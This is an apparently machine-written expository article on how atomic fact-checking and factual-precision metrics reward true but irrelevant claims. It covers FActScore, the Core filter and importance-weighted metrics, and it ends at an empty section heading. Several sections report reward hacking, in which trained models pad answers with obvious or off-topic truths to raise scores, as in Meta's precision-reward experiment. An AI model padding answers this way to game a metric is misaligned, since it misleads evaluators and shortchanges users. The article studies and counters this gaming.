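# True but Irrelevant Reasoning Steps: What Atomic Fact-Checking Misses

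## What checking claims one at a time leaves out

Atomic fact-checking methods judge text written by an AI system. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. The methods were developed for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose answers often run to several paragraphs and mix correct details with invented ones. Evaluators now check a model's written reasoning about a problem in much the same way, step by step.

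Both kinds of check can pass a statement that is true but contributes nothing. The statement may be irrelevant to the question, the written argument may hold without it, or the model may not have used it to reach its answer. These situations require different tests, and the field's terminology does not always distinguish them.

### From text to score

Evaluators split long answers into separate claims because a long answer is seldom wholly right or wholly wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built *FActScore*, a metric for biographies, and found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information and that 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A judge who requires everything to be right would give zero both to an answer that is two-thirds correct and to one that is one-tenth correct.

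A claim-level verifier splits a text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, and judges whether evidence supports each one. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two atomic claims, one about her birthplace and one about the prizes, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe this as the dominant way to check long model outputs, and set out its stages:

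1. A language model turns each sentence of the text into claims.
2. A search component looks up each claim in a source such as Wikipedia or the web and returns a few snippets of evidence.
3. Another model takes the claim with its snippets and outputs a label, "supported" or "not supported".
4. A final calculation combines the labels into one judgment on the text.

The usual calculation is an average, known as factual precision. If the extraction stage yields T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

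P = S / T.

If seven of an answer's ten claims are supported, its factual precision is 0.7. Some evaluators use a stricter rule and pass a text only if every claim in it is supported, as Magomere and colleagues do when they grade single sentences. Adding a true but irrelevant claim can raise factual precision, but it doesn't change the verdict under the stricter rule.

Both S and T are less exact than the formula suggests. "Supported" means that the search found evidence for the claim, and Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim without retrieved evidence gets the same label as a false one. T depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. Across the same six evaluation settings, Magomere and colleagues report an average of 22.92 claims per input from FActScore's splitter, 8.14 from their own and 1.66 from a third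 system. The weight of one pointless remark in the average therefore depends partly on which splitter is used.

### Why the link to the question disappears

Careless splitting of responses into claims is not the main problem. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. They found that 409 matched their source responses and only 13 needed surrounding context to make sense.

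Checking claims one at a time misses irrelevant steps because evaluators' criteria for a good atomic claim don't include relevance. Magomere and colleagues list five criteria: the claim has the level of detail the verifier expects, evidence can settle it, the original sentence entails it (the claim must be true if the sentence is), a reader can interpret it in isolation, and the set of claims covers every checkable fact in the sentence. The last criterion requires the splitter to extract pointless facts along with useful ones.

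The most damaging requirement is that each claim make sense on its own. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) uses an extraction prompt that requires each fact to be understandable "WITHOUT seeing the original query". The requirement is reasonable because a search engine cannot do much with "he won it twice". But a claim that stands alone also loses most of its logical connections to the claims around it, such as "because" and "therefore". Magomere and colleagues trained a decomposer that preserves causal and temporal relations within a sentence, but it does not record how one sentence relates to the next.

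Designers can reintroduce the question when the verifier judges claims. The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) receives the question, a reference answer, the claim and its evidence, then labels the claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts in the answer's favor. Such a verifier can in principle catch a true but off-topic claim. But because it still judges claims one at a time, it has little information about whether other parts of the answer depend on a given claim.

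### Averaging claims that matter unequally

Factual precision gives each claim the same weight, which Min and colleagues state openly as an assumption of their metric. A worked example in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) shows how badly an average can mislead when this assumption fails. Someone predicts that a specimen has an electrical resistance of 10 ohms, but it measures 100. On a scale that subtracts the relative error from one, the prediction scores 0.1. Adding nine fully accurate claims about marks that play no part in the measurement raises the average to (0.1 + 9)/10, or 0.91, although the resistance prediction is no more accurate.

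The same arithmetic governs factual precision. Adding k supported claims to an answer changes its score from S/T to

(S + k) / (T + k),

which is higher than before whenever the original answer contained at least one unsupported claim, and which approaches 1 as k grows. If every original claim had support, the score was already 1 and stays there. Padding, which means adding true but unneeded material, therefore pays off in flawed answers and is merely free in perfect ones.

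Evaluators often report a second measure alongside precision. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses factual recall, which measures how many of the facts relevant to the question appear in the answer. Recall falls when an answer omits relevant facts, so it reveals when a model avoids errors by writing very little, but adding irrelevant material does not lower it.

### Ana's change

A small example keeps the issues apart. Ana buys four pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Her written solution has three steps:

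- 4 × 3 = 12
- 12 is even
- 20 − 12 = 8

All three claims are true, so a claim-level verifier would score the solution 3/3. The answer is also correct. But the solution never uses the remark that 12 is even. Without it, the solution would be shorter and still get a perfect score, 2/2.

If a language model had written these steps, they would be a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A reader might want to know four things about each step.

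| | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 is even | 20 − 12 = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it follow from earlier statements? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a later step need it? | Yes, the subtraction | No | It gives the answer |
| Did the model use it? | The text cannot settle this | The text cannot settle this | The text cannot settle this |

Factual precision covers only the row on truth. Many step-by-step evaluations also cover the row on what follows. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a supplied text, passes a step when the text supports its claims or when they are "logically derivable" from it. This improves on plain fact-checking because it catches steps that are true but not warranted by the text. It does not catch the remark about 12, because "12 is even" could not be false, and by the standard definition of entailment such a statement follows from any premises,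 including ones about the price of pens.

An evaluator has to read the rest of the solution to know whether a later step needs the remark that a number is even. The method in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) judges each step's relevance using only the question and the steps before it. An evaluator working that way can suspect that evenness won't matter in an arithmetic problem about change, but it would have to guess in a longer problem, where the solution might depend on parity ten lines later.

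Checking the last row requires an experiment, because a model might have settled on 8 as soon as it processed the question and then written steps that look like a derivation. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose altering a step that ought to affect the solution and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, one could replace "12" with "13" in the first line and have the model continue. If it ends with 7, the written multiplication had some effect on the answer. If it still ends with 8, the line is weak evidence about how the model got there.

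Some of the confusion in this area comes from different uses of the word "faithful". Nwadike and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, while *GRACE* calls a step faithful if the supplied text supports it. "12 is even" is faithful in the *GRACE* sense whether or not the model relied on it.

### How a standard taxonomy divides the same ground

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) surveys the field and sorts its criteria into four categories. These categories don't neatly match the rows of the table, and the differences are instructive.

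Factuality means that reliable sources support the information in a step. It includes groundedness, the narrower requirement that the step match what the problem states, such as the price of 3 dollars. Validity means that the step has no logical errors. Some researchers define this as entailment by earlier steps, and others, especially in mathematics, define it simply as correctness. The truth of "4 × 3 = 12" would therefore usually come under validity in the survey, although in everyday terms it is a matter of fact.

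A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it presupposes. If Ana's subtraction came before her multiplication, it would use the 12 before any step had produced it. The subtraction would still be valid in the survey's terms, since it can eventually be deduced from the problem, but it would be incoherent. The table's row on what follows from earlier statements covers both validity and coherence.

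Utility, the contribution a step makes to reaching the correct final answer, comes closest to measuring whether the step is needed. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two ways to measure it, which give different results for Ana's remark. The narrower measure, progress, compares the step with a known solution. A sensible reference solution to the pen problem doesn't mention evenness, so the remark fails. The broader measure, value, is estimated by letting a model continue from the step many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. Continuations that start just after "12 is even" should reach 8 about as often as those that start just before it, so the remark would get a high value simply because it does no harm.

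Utility also differs from need because it depends on the correct answer, while need is a relation between steps in the written argument, whether or not they are correct. If Ana had written "4 × 3 = 13" and "20 − 13 = 7", her subtraction would still have needed her multiplication. Lee and Hockenmaier say that validity and utility differ mainly in steps that are logically wrong but still reach the right answer. They pay much less attention to steps that are valid but useless, like Ana's remark.

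None of the four categories covers whether the model used a step. The closest measure in the survey compares the probability a model assigns to the correct answer with and without the written reasoning. This shows how much information the reasoning carries about the answer, so the survey classifies it under utility.

It is also unclear how well automated judges can distinguish these categories. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded whole solutions on a version of this taxonomy that replaced validity with "faithfulness", meaning internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. The grades for faithfulness, coherence and utility rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Factuality correlated with the other three at only 0.35 to 0.61. These lower correlations support the main point about fact-checking,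 that a good factuality score is a rather weak indicator of reasoning quality. The higher ones are harder to interpret. Consistent solutions may also tend to be economical, or the three grades may all reflect a single overall assessment. In the second case, the judge would have difficulty identifying a step that is sound but unnecessary.

### Three kinds of irrelevance

A filler claim is a supported claim that does not address the question asked. Amatya and colleagues use the term for long-form answers, which may list facts without making an argument. If Ana's solution ended with the statement that pens contain ink, that statement would be filler.

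A redundant step is a correct step, such as "12 is even", that can be removed without breaking the argument. Whether a step is redundant depends on the rest of the argument, so a step can look remote from the question and still be indispensable. For example, "4 × 3 = 12" does not by itself give Ana's change, and a crude relevance filter might discard it even though the argument needs it.

A decorative step is a written reasoning step with little or no causal effect on the model's answer. The term comes from *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which estimates such effects by altering the numbers in a model's reasoning. This standard is based on the model's behavior, so a step can be decorative even if the written argument needs it. The multiplication is decorative, for example, if changing Ana's 12 to 13 leaves the model's answer at 8. The reverse also happens, when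 a model's answer depends on a step the argument doesn't need.

Self-checking is the clearest example of that reverse case. Suppose Ana adds a final line, "8 + 12 = 20". The line is redundant, since the solution was already complete and nothing follows it, but checking is good practice. Zhao and colleagues illustrate how much such a line can matter. They corrupted the numbers earlier in a model's reasoning, left a correct checking step in place, and asked for the answer again. In one of their two examples, the model ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. In the other, which had the same kind of written check, the model followed it and recovered the right answer.

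An unneeded step may also be worth keeping because it helps the reader. Nwadike and colleagues note that people use written reasoning for debugging and education as well as for evaluation, and a pupil may want a line that a mathematician would skip. Even trained annotators disagree about what an explanation requires. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of science explanations, which one group of researchers marked as necessary and another as unnecessary. An evaluator who penalizes every removable step would penalize checks and helpful explanations as well as padding. It makes more sense to ask what a step is for, and not to count it as evidence of a better answer when it isn't.

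### When the score becomes a target

Credit matters most when developers use the score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected value of R(x, y), the reward for giving response y to prompt x. The training procedure has no access to what the developers intended R to reward.

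Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, one source is evaluators that respond to superficial features such as length. Amatya and colleagues describe another case, in which the reward counts a claim as correct whenever evidence supports it, even if the claim is irrelevant to the prompt.

In the pen problem, suppose a model writes "20 − 12 = 9". With only the multiplication and the subtraction, its factual precision is 1/2. Adding "12 is even" raises that to 2/3, and eight such remarks raise it to 9/10, though Ana's change is still wrong. Correcting the subtraction would raise it to 2/2, so the corrected answer earns a higher reward than the padded one. But training can only reinforce improvements that the model actually produces. To correct the subtraction, the model has to find its mistake, whereas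 remarks about the number 12 are easy to produce and almost never false.

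## Padding a biography with obvious truths: FActScore and the Core filter

Padding an answer with obvious truths, like the eight remarks about the number 12, also raises scores on published metrics. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a language model can get a high FActScore by stating the obvious about a person. It also introduces a filter, called Core, that removes most of the gain from this padding.

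### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

To compute a FActScore, an evaluator prompts a model with "Tell me a bio of" and a name, then checks the claims in its answer against English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist mostly of specific facts that nobody disputes, and Wikipedia because it covers people fairly well and seldom contradicts itself. Their first study used biographies of 183 people, and they paid freelancers to correct how the text had been split into facts and to label each fact. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5 percent. These systems date from early 2023, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

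If a fact clearly had nothing to do with the prompt, the freelancers marked it "Irrelevant" and did not look it up. Roughly 10 to 16 percent of the facts received this label, depending on the system, and they lowered the score as much as errors did. For ChatGPT, the published percentages give 50.0 / (50.0 + 27.5 + 8.3) = 0.583, where 8.3 is the figure for irrelevant facts.

Min and colleagues dropped that label when they automated the metric to avoid paying about $4 per biography. The automatic version follows the usual stages of splitting, search and judgment, and can only label a fact true or false. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but nobody had written the biographies in that comparison to earn a high score.

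Restoring the label might not stop padding. "Adil Rami exists" is about the right person, so an annotator could reasonably call it relevant. It fails to address the request only because anyone asking for a biography already assumes he exists.

### Why a penalty on short answers doesn't help

Take a biography in which evidence supports six of ten claims. By the earlier formula, (S + k)/(T + k), ten obvious truths raise its score from 0.6 to 16/20, or 0.8, and leave all four errors in place. In general the gain is

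k(T − S) / [T(T + k)],

which is larger when the original text has more errors. Padding can also beat honest improvement. Correcting one of the four errors would raise the score to 7/10, whereas adding four obvious truths would raise it to 10/14, or 0.71.

Adding specific details to a biography tends to lower its score, whereas adding platitudes raises it. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a biography were less likely to be supported, perhaps because models have seen them less often in training and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

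FActScore's software does include a length penalty, but it applies only to short answers. Without it, a model could state one safe fact and score 100 percent. The code that Min (2023) released multiplies the score of any answer with ten or fewer facts by

exp(1 − 10/T),

and leaves longer answers alone. According to the software's documentation by Min and colleagues, ten facts correspond to about two sentences. The code contains no deduction for repetition or excess length.

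Padding raises the score more for very short answers because of the length penalty. An answer with five claims, three of them supported, has a factual precision of 0.6, which the penalty cuts to about 0.22. If the answer adds five obvious truths, eight of its ten claims are supported and the penalty no longer applies, so the score rises to 0.8. Padding also raises the average number of facts, which Min and colleagues advise reporting alongside the score and which their documentation treats as an indication of factual recall.

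### Training models to state the obvious

Jiang and colleagues first demonstrated the problem with a prompt. An ordinary biography of the French footballer Adil Rami, covering his position, his time at AC Milan and his charity work, scored 81.5 percent. They then asked for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about him, repeated in different words. The resulting claims, that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league, scored 100 percent.

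This is one example, and the prompt asked for bad writing. For a broader test, Jiang and colleagues trained models to write this way when given the normal biography prompt. They collected 1,024 people from Wikidata, excluding names linked to more than one Wikipedia page so that the checker could not confuse two people. They wrote a few sample texts by hand and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce more in two styles. The uninformative style consists of statements true of nearly everyone. The appendix's sample text for the South Korean actor Song Kang includes "Song Kang has a name" and "Song Kang won't live forever". The repetitive style restates one easy fact up to about twenty times. They trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to imitate each style and tested them on 112 held-out people.

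| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

Without the Core filter, GPT-2's uninformative biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less reliably for GPT-2, probably because the model first has to produce a true fact to repeat. With Core, the ordinary biographies scored highest. However, the models learned these styles from examples, not by training on the score. The experiment shows how much padding can raise the score, but not whether a model trained to raise it would learn to pad.

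A second experiment mixed padding with real content. Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify each with probability one half, and merged the results into new texts. They then appended uninformative sentences from the models they had trained to pad. Without Core, the original biographies scored 54.0 percent and the corrupted ones 47.7. Adding six padding sentences raised the corrupted texts to 54.2, just above the originals, and adding ten raised them to 57.0. With Core, the originals scored 49.6, while the corrupted texts started at 41.0 and stayed between 41 and 43 however much padding followed.

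Core also worked on other subjects and metrics, but it sometimes lowered the scores of ordinary text. For medical questions, Jiang and colleagues used SAFE, a metric that checks claims against web search results. Core cut the score of Mistral's uninformative answers from 83.6 to 4.2 percent, but it also cut the score of the ordinary answers from 83.4 to 71.3 percent. The ordinary answers may have lost points because they contain easy claims too, and removing those claims gives the errors more weight.

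### How Core chooses the claims that count

Core sits between the splitter and the verifier, and works with the claims from any splitter.

1. An entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, compares each claim with the passage it came from. The user sets the minimum share of selected claims that must follow from their passages, which limits the effect of splitting errors.
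2. The entailment model compares every pair of claims in both directions. If either claim entails the other, Core can keep at most one of them.
3. Each claim receives a weight for informativeness. The user supplies a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". Another model estimates p(c | h), the probability of claim c given a statement h from this list.
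4. An optimizer selects the permitted set of claims with the highest total weight.
5. The verifier checks only the selected claims, and the score is the supported share of those.

The weight is

w(c) = min over h of [−log p(c | h)].

A claim that is nearly certain given one of the listed statements gets a weight near zero, and a surprising claim gets a high one. Core subtracts a small constant so that the emptiest claims have negative weights and the optimizer leaves them out. The selection in step 4 is an integer programming problem, meaning that the variables must be whole numbers. Each xᵢ is 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it doesn't, and the optimizer maximizes

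Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or the reverse,

along with the condition from step 1.

For example, suppose a short text about Marie Curie yields four claims. The probabilities here are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Claim | Supported? | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie existed | Yes | 1.00 | 0 |
| Marie Curie was a scientist | Yes | 0.10 | 2.3 |
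| Marie Curie was a physicist | Yes | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Marie Curie was born in Paris | No | 0.02 | 3.9 |

Three of the four claims are true, so ordinary factual precision is 3/4. Core drops the claim that Curie existed. It can't keep both "scientist" and "physicist", since a physicist is a scientist, so it keeps "physicist", which is more informative. That leaves "physicist" and the false birthplace, with a total weight of 6.9 and a score of 1/2. If the text also said that Curie breathed and that she worked in science, ordinary precision would rise to 5/6, but Core would discard both additions and its score would stay at 1/2.

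The weights also penalize a model that lists every possible answer. If a model writes that a coin lands heads and also that it lands tails, one of the two claims will be right and the score will be 50 percent. But if the splitter also extracts the combined claim, that the coin lands both heads and tails, Core selects that claim over the other two because it is so improbable, and the score is 0.

### What the filter lets through

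Core does not filter out a surprising fact just because it is about the wrong subject. If the text on Curie added that Warsaw lies on the Vistula, no statement on the list would make that claim likely and no other claim would entail it. Core would keep it, and the score would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Jiang and colleagues therefore offer an optional relevance factor, which multiplies a claim's weight by 1 if a language model rates the sentence it came from as relevant, and by 0 otherwise. The Vistula claim could still count if it came from the sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw, which lies on the Vistula."

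A model can also pad a biography with relevant facts. The weights determine which claims Core selects, but every selected claim counts equally in the score, so a model could still raise its average by listing minor, distinct, true details about Curie's life. Core makes padding harder by requiring knowledge of the subject, which is why GPT-2 does so badly under it. A model that knows many safe details would have less trouble.

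Core is poorly suited to arguments because it treats entailment as a sign of duplication, while later steps in a derivation should follow from earlier ones. Core compares claims in pairs, so it can keep a conclusion that needs two premises together, but if a conclusion follows from one earlier step, Core can keep only one of the two. Under the strict definition of entailment, Ana's three lines about the pens all entail one another, since none of them could be false, and Core would keep only one. The statistical model that Core uses might not detect all of these entailments. But neither informativeness nor relevance measures whether the subtraction needs the multiplication, or whether any step needs the remark that 12 is even.

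Jiang and colleagues do not claim that Core stops every form of manipulation, and they note that its accuracy depends on the models it uses. The choice of entailment model seems to matter little, at least for ordinary biographies, since scores computed with three different models had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99.

### Raising a score without adding facts

Padding raises a FActScore only if the added claims are true, but some metrics give higher scores to text that contains no facts. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics that measure whether a summary is consistent with its source document. Most of these metrics are models trained for this or a related task. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence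 asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

These phrases alone scored more than 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four of the six metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). Appending them to real summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The metrics had apparently learned to associate certain wording with accuracy. Averaging in true claims can't explain the gains, because the phrases make no claim about the subject.

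In another test, closer to ordinary padding, they appended random sentences from the source to summaries that contained errors. Most of the metrics then gave the summaries higher scores, often raising them as much as a real correction did, although every error was still there.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency directly, was hardly affected by either manipulation, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it ranked an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the source was accurate. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that their phrases are unlike normal summaries, but argue that people use these metrics as if they worked on any text. They recommend scoring methods that prioritize a document's main content.

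### Weighting by importance and measuring omissions

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, still weights all claims equally, and Amatya and colleagues found in 2026 that the newer metric VeriScore still gives credit for irrelevant and repeated claims. Other recent metrics weight claims by importance, which reduces, to varying degrees, how much padding raises a score.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) divides the total weight of the supported claims by the total weight of all claims. Suppose the original ten claims, six of them supported, have a weight of 1 each, and ten obvious truths are added with a weight of 0.1 each. The padding raises the score from 0.6 to 7/11, or about 0.64, compared with 0.8 if all claims were weighted equally. The incentive to pad is much smaller, but it disappears only if padding gets a weight of zero.

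*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter approach that leaves unimportant claims out of the calculation. Wanner also worked on Core. A language model labels each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the query, without considering whether it is true. The main precision score, VITAL, is the share of vital claims that are supported. In answers to questions with a single correct answer, about 4 of 22 claims were vital on average. One false vital claim therefore lowers the score by roughly 23 points, compared with 4 or 5 if all claims counted equally.

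Wanner and colleagues tested the idea on 6,733 queries by having a model remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. One altered answer called Geronimo a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. FActScore hardly changed when the key information was missing, and fell by only about 5 to 7 percent when it was wrong. The experiment tested errors rather than padding, but the method should also exclude "Geronimo existed" if the labels are right. Repeating a vital truth could still raise the score, since VITAL doesn't remove duplicates. Wanner and colleagues also define a version that flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support, and repeating true claims cannot remove that flag.

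Measuring omissions partly protects against padding. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates explanations of motor-racing strategy against complete race data, so the evaluator can list the facts that mattered and count how many the explanation covers. *Beyond Precision* weights this kind of recall by importance, so core biographical details count for more. Either approach would expose the repetitive text about Adil Rami, which leaves out nearly everything a biography should contain.

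Padding in an otherwise informative answer is harder to catch this way. *Beyond Precision* combines precision and recall in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. If an answer's recall is 0.5 and padding raises its precision from 0.6 to 0.8, its F1 score rises from 0.55 to 0.62.

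## Training a model on factual precision: Meta's experiment and a 2026 reproduction

The padding described so far came from prompts, hand-picked examples and arithmetic. The problem is harder when a developer rewards a model for factual precision and lets it find its own way to a higher score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment at Meta in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The model's answers drifted away from the question, so they added a term to the reward to stop this. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce this method and four others.

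The two papers give firm evidence that filler raises a precision reward. There is weaker evidence that training on such a reward makes a model write more filler, and the reproduction adds little to it.

### How VeriScore counts claims

Both teams scored long answers with VeriScore, a metric that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE* to replace FActScore and SAFE. The older metrics extract every claim, but VeriScore extracts only verifiable ones, meaning those that describe an event or state in the real world. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. SAFE's splitter produced the claim "3.2 is a number", which is similar to Ana's remark that 12 is even. When three annotators compared the two metrics' claim lists for 120 texts, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

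VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence with the sentences around it and, if the text answers a question, the question too. It uses the question to work out what words like "he" refer to, but does not judge relevance. Each extracted claim then becomes a Google query, and a language model decides whether up to ten search results support the claim.

The final score, called F1@K, is the harmonic mean of factual precision, S/T, and a kind of recall:

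R = min(S / K, 1).

K is the median number of claims that the models under comparison produce for that type of prompt. This recall counts supported claims of any kind, so filler raises it even when the answer covers no more of the relevant facts. Suppose K is 20 and an answer has ten claims, six of them supported. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.3 and its F1@K is 0.4. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises both precision and recall to 0.8, which doubles the F1@K.

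Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favors long answers and penalizes short, direct ones if other models add "auxiliary information". Later users have sometimes interpreted the metric more broadly. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same formula and calls its recall component "helpfulness".

### Meta's reward

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write a chain of thought before its answer. Another model wrote the 7,000 fact-seeking training questions, such as "How does a typical credit card's interest calculation work?" Training had two stages. In the first, the model answered each of 3,000 questions ten times and learned to imitate the most precise answer. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote four answers to each remaining question, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely.

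This method must score every answer during training, and the original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

Their reward has three terms:

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ.

S is the number of supported claims, which the paper calls F. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

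The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. Padding an answer with true claims raises this term much as it raises ordinary precision. If evidence supports six of ten claims, the term is 6/11, or 0.55. Adding ten filler claims that are true raises it to 16/21, or 0.76.

Because of the 1 added to the denominator, padding can raise the term even in an answer without errors. For example, adding ten true filler claims to ten correct ones raises it from 10/11 to 20/21. Amatya and colleagues point out that, in general, the term grows with the number of claims for any fixed precision above zero. An answer that only states a lack of knowledge about the subject, and so makes no claims, gets 0.

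The second term is meant to discourage very short answers by rewarding detail, which Chen and colleagues measure by the number of supported claims. Because of the logarithm, each additional claim adds less to the reward than the one before. At their lower setting, λ = 0.01, the ten fillers add only about 0.009 to the reward through this term.

The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. The original Llama model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether that answer or the trained model's is better. It is instructed to consider which answer follows the user's request and has higher quality, to disregard length, and not to verify facts. It therefore compares whole answers and doesn't check each claim for relevance.

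With μ = 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. Ten fillers add 0.22 to the flawed answer above, and four would outweigh losing the comparison. In the answer with ten supported claims and no errors, ten fillers add only 0.04, too little to make up for losing the comparison. The judge therefore deters padding more in accurate answers than in inaccurate ones, where padding raises the reward most.

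### What each term changed

Chen and colleagues added the judge because of a problem they saw in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were "not readily available", and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts on that subject. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but only its first sentence was about Wildes.

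They trained the model with different versions of the reward to measure the effect of each term, then tested it on six sets of questions, including biographies. They checked the claims with the original VeriScore software. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the training judge, compared each answer with the untrained model's answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, so 50 percent means no overall change.

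| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

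Training on precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points and lowered the win rate to 43.5 percent. Chen and colleagues take the lower win rate as a sign of reward hacking, with some facts less relevant to the question. But the claim counts suggest that much of the precision gain was genuine. Unsupported claims fell by more than half, and padding does not remove errors. If the model had only cut its unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.1, and kept its supported claims at 23.5, the ratio of the average counts would have risen from 52 to 70 percent. The extra supported claims account for the remaining rise to 75 percent. (These ratios differ slightly from the precision figures in the table, which are averages over individual answers.)

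The detail term had an effect much more like padding. With it, the model made 8.3 more supported claims per answer than when trained on precision alone, and slightly more unsupported ones. The additional precision therefore came entirely from adding true claims, and the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. Chen and colleagues examined the answers and found that the model had inflated both measures with general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

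Adding the judge to the precision reward reversed the loss of quality. The win rate was 54.4 percent, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version, which has no detail term, as their main model. When they used all three terms and raised λ to 0.1, supported claims rose to 44.2 per answer, but the win rate fell back to 45.7 percent. A judge in the reward is therefore not enough unless it has enough weight to offset the incentive to add claims.

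### Reading a lower win rate

A win rate measures general quality, so it can fall for reasons other than irrelevance. GPT-4o's instructions came from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. An answer might lose because it is vague, repetitive or badly organized, or because training removed impressive but false details. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained Llama model described a deadly riot, a fire and a philosopher who supposedly worked there as a psychiatrist. A judge that doesn't check facts could mistake these inventions for thoroughness.

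The main model's answer to the same question was more accurate, but it gave both the hospital's address and its founding date twice, and it remarked that Bellevue, "like many healthcare facilities", had played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic. One example can't establish how common this was, but it illustrates how an answer with a good precision score can include sentences that tell the reader little.

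Chen and colleagues did not have humans validate these results, citing the cost. They acknowledge that training against one verification system may adapt a model to that system's quirks, and they reduced this risk by using different models for training and evaluation. The evidence for irrelevance consists of the win rates and their own reading of the answers. They did not publish a count of irrelevant claims before and after training, which would have been the most direct test.

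### When a precision reward produces caution or vagueness

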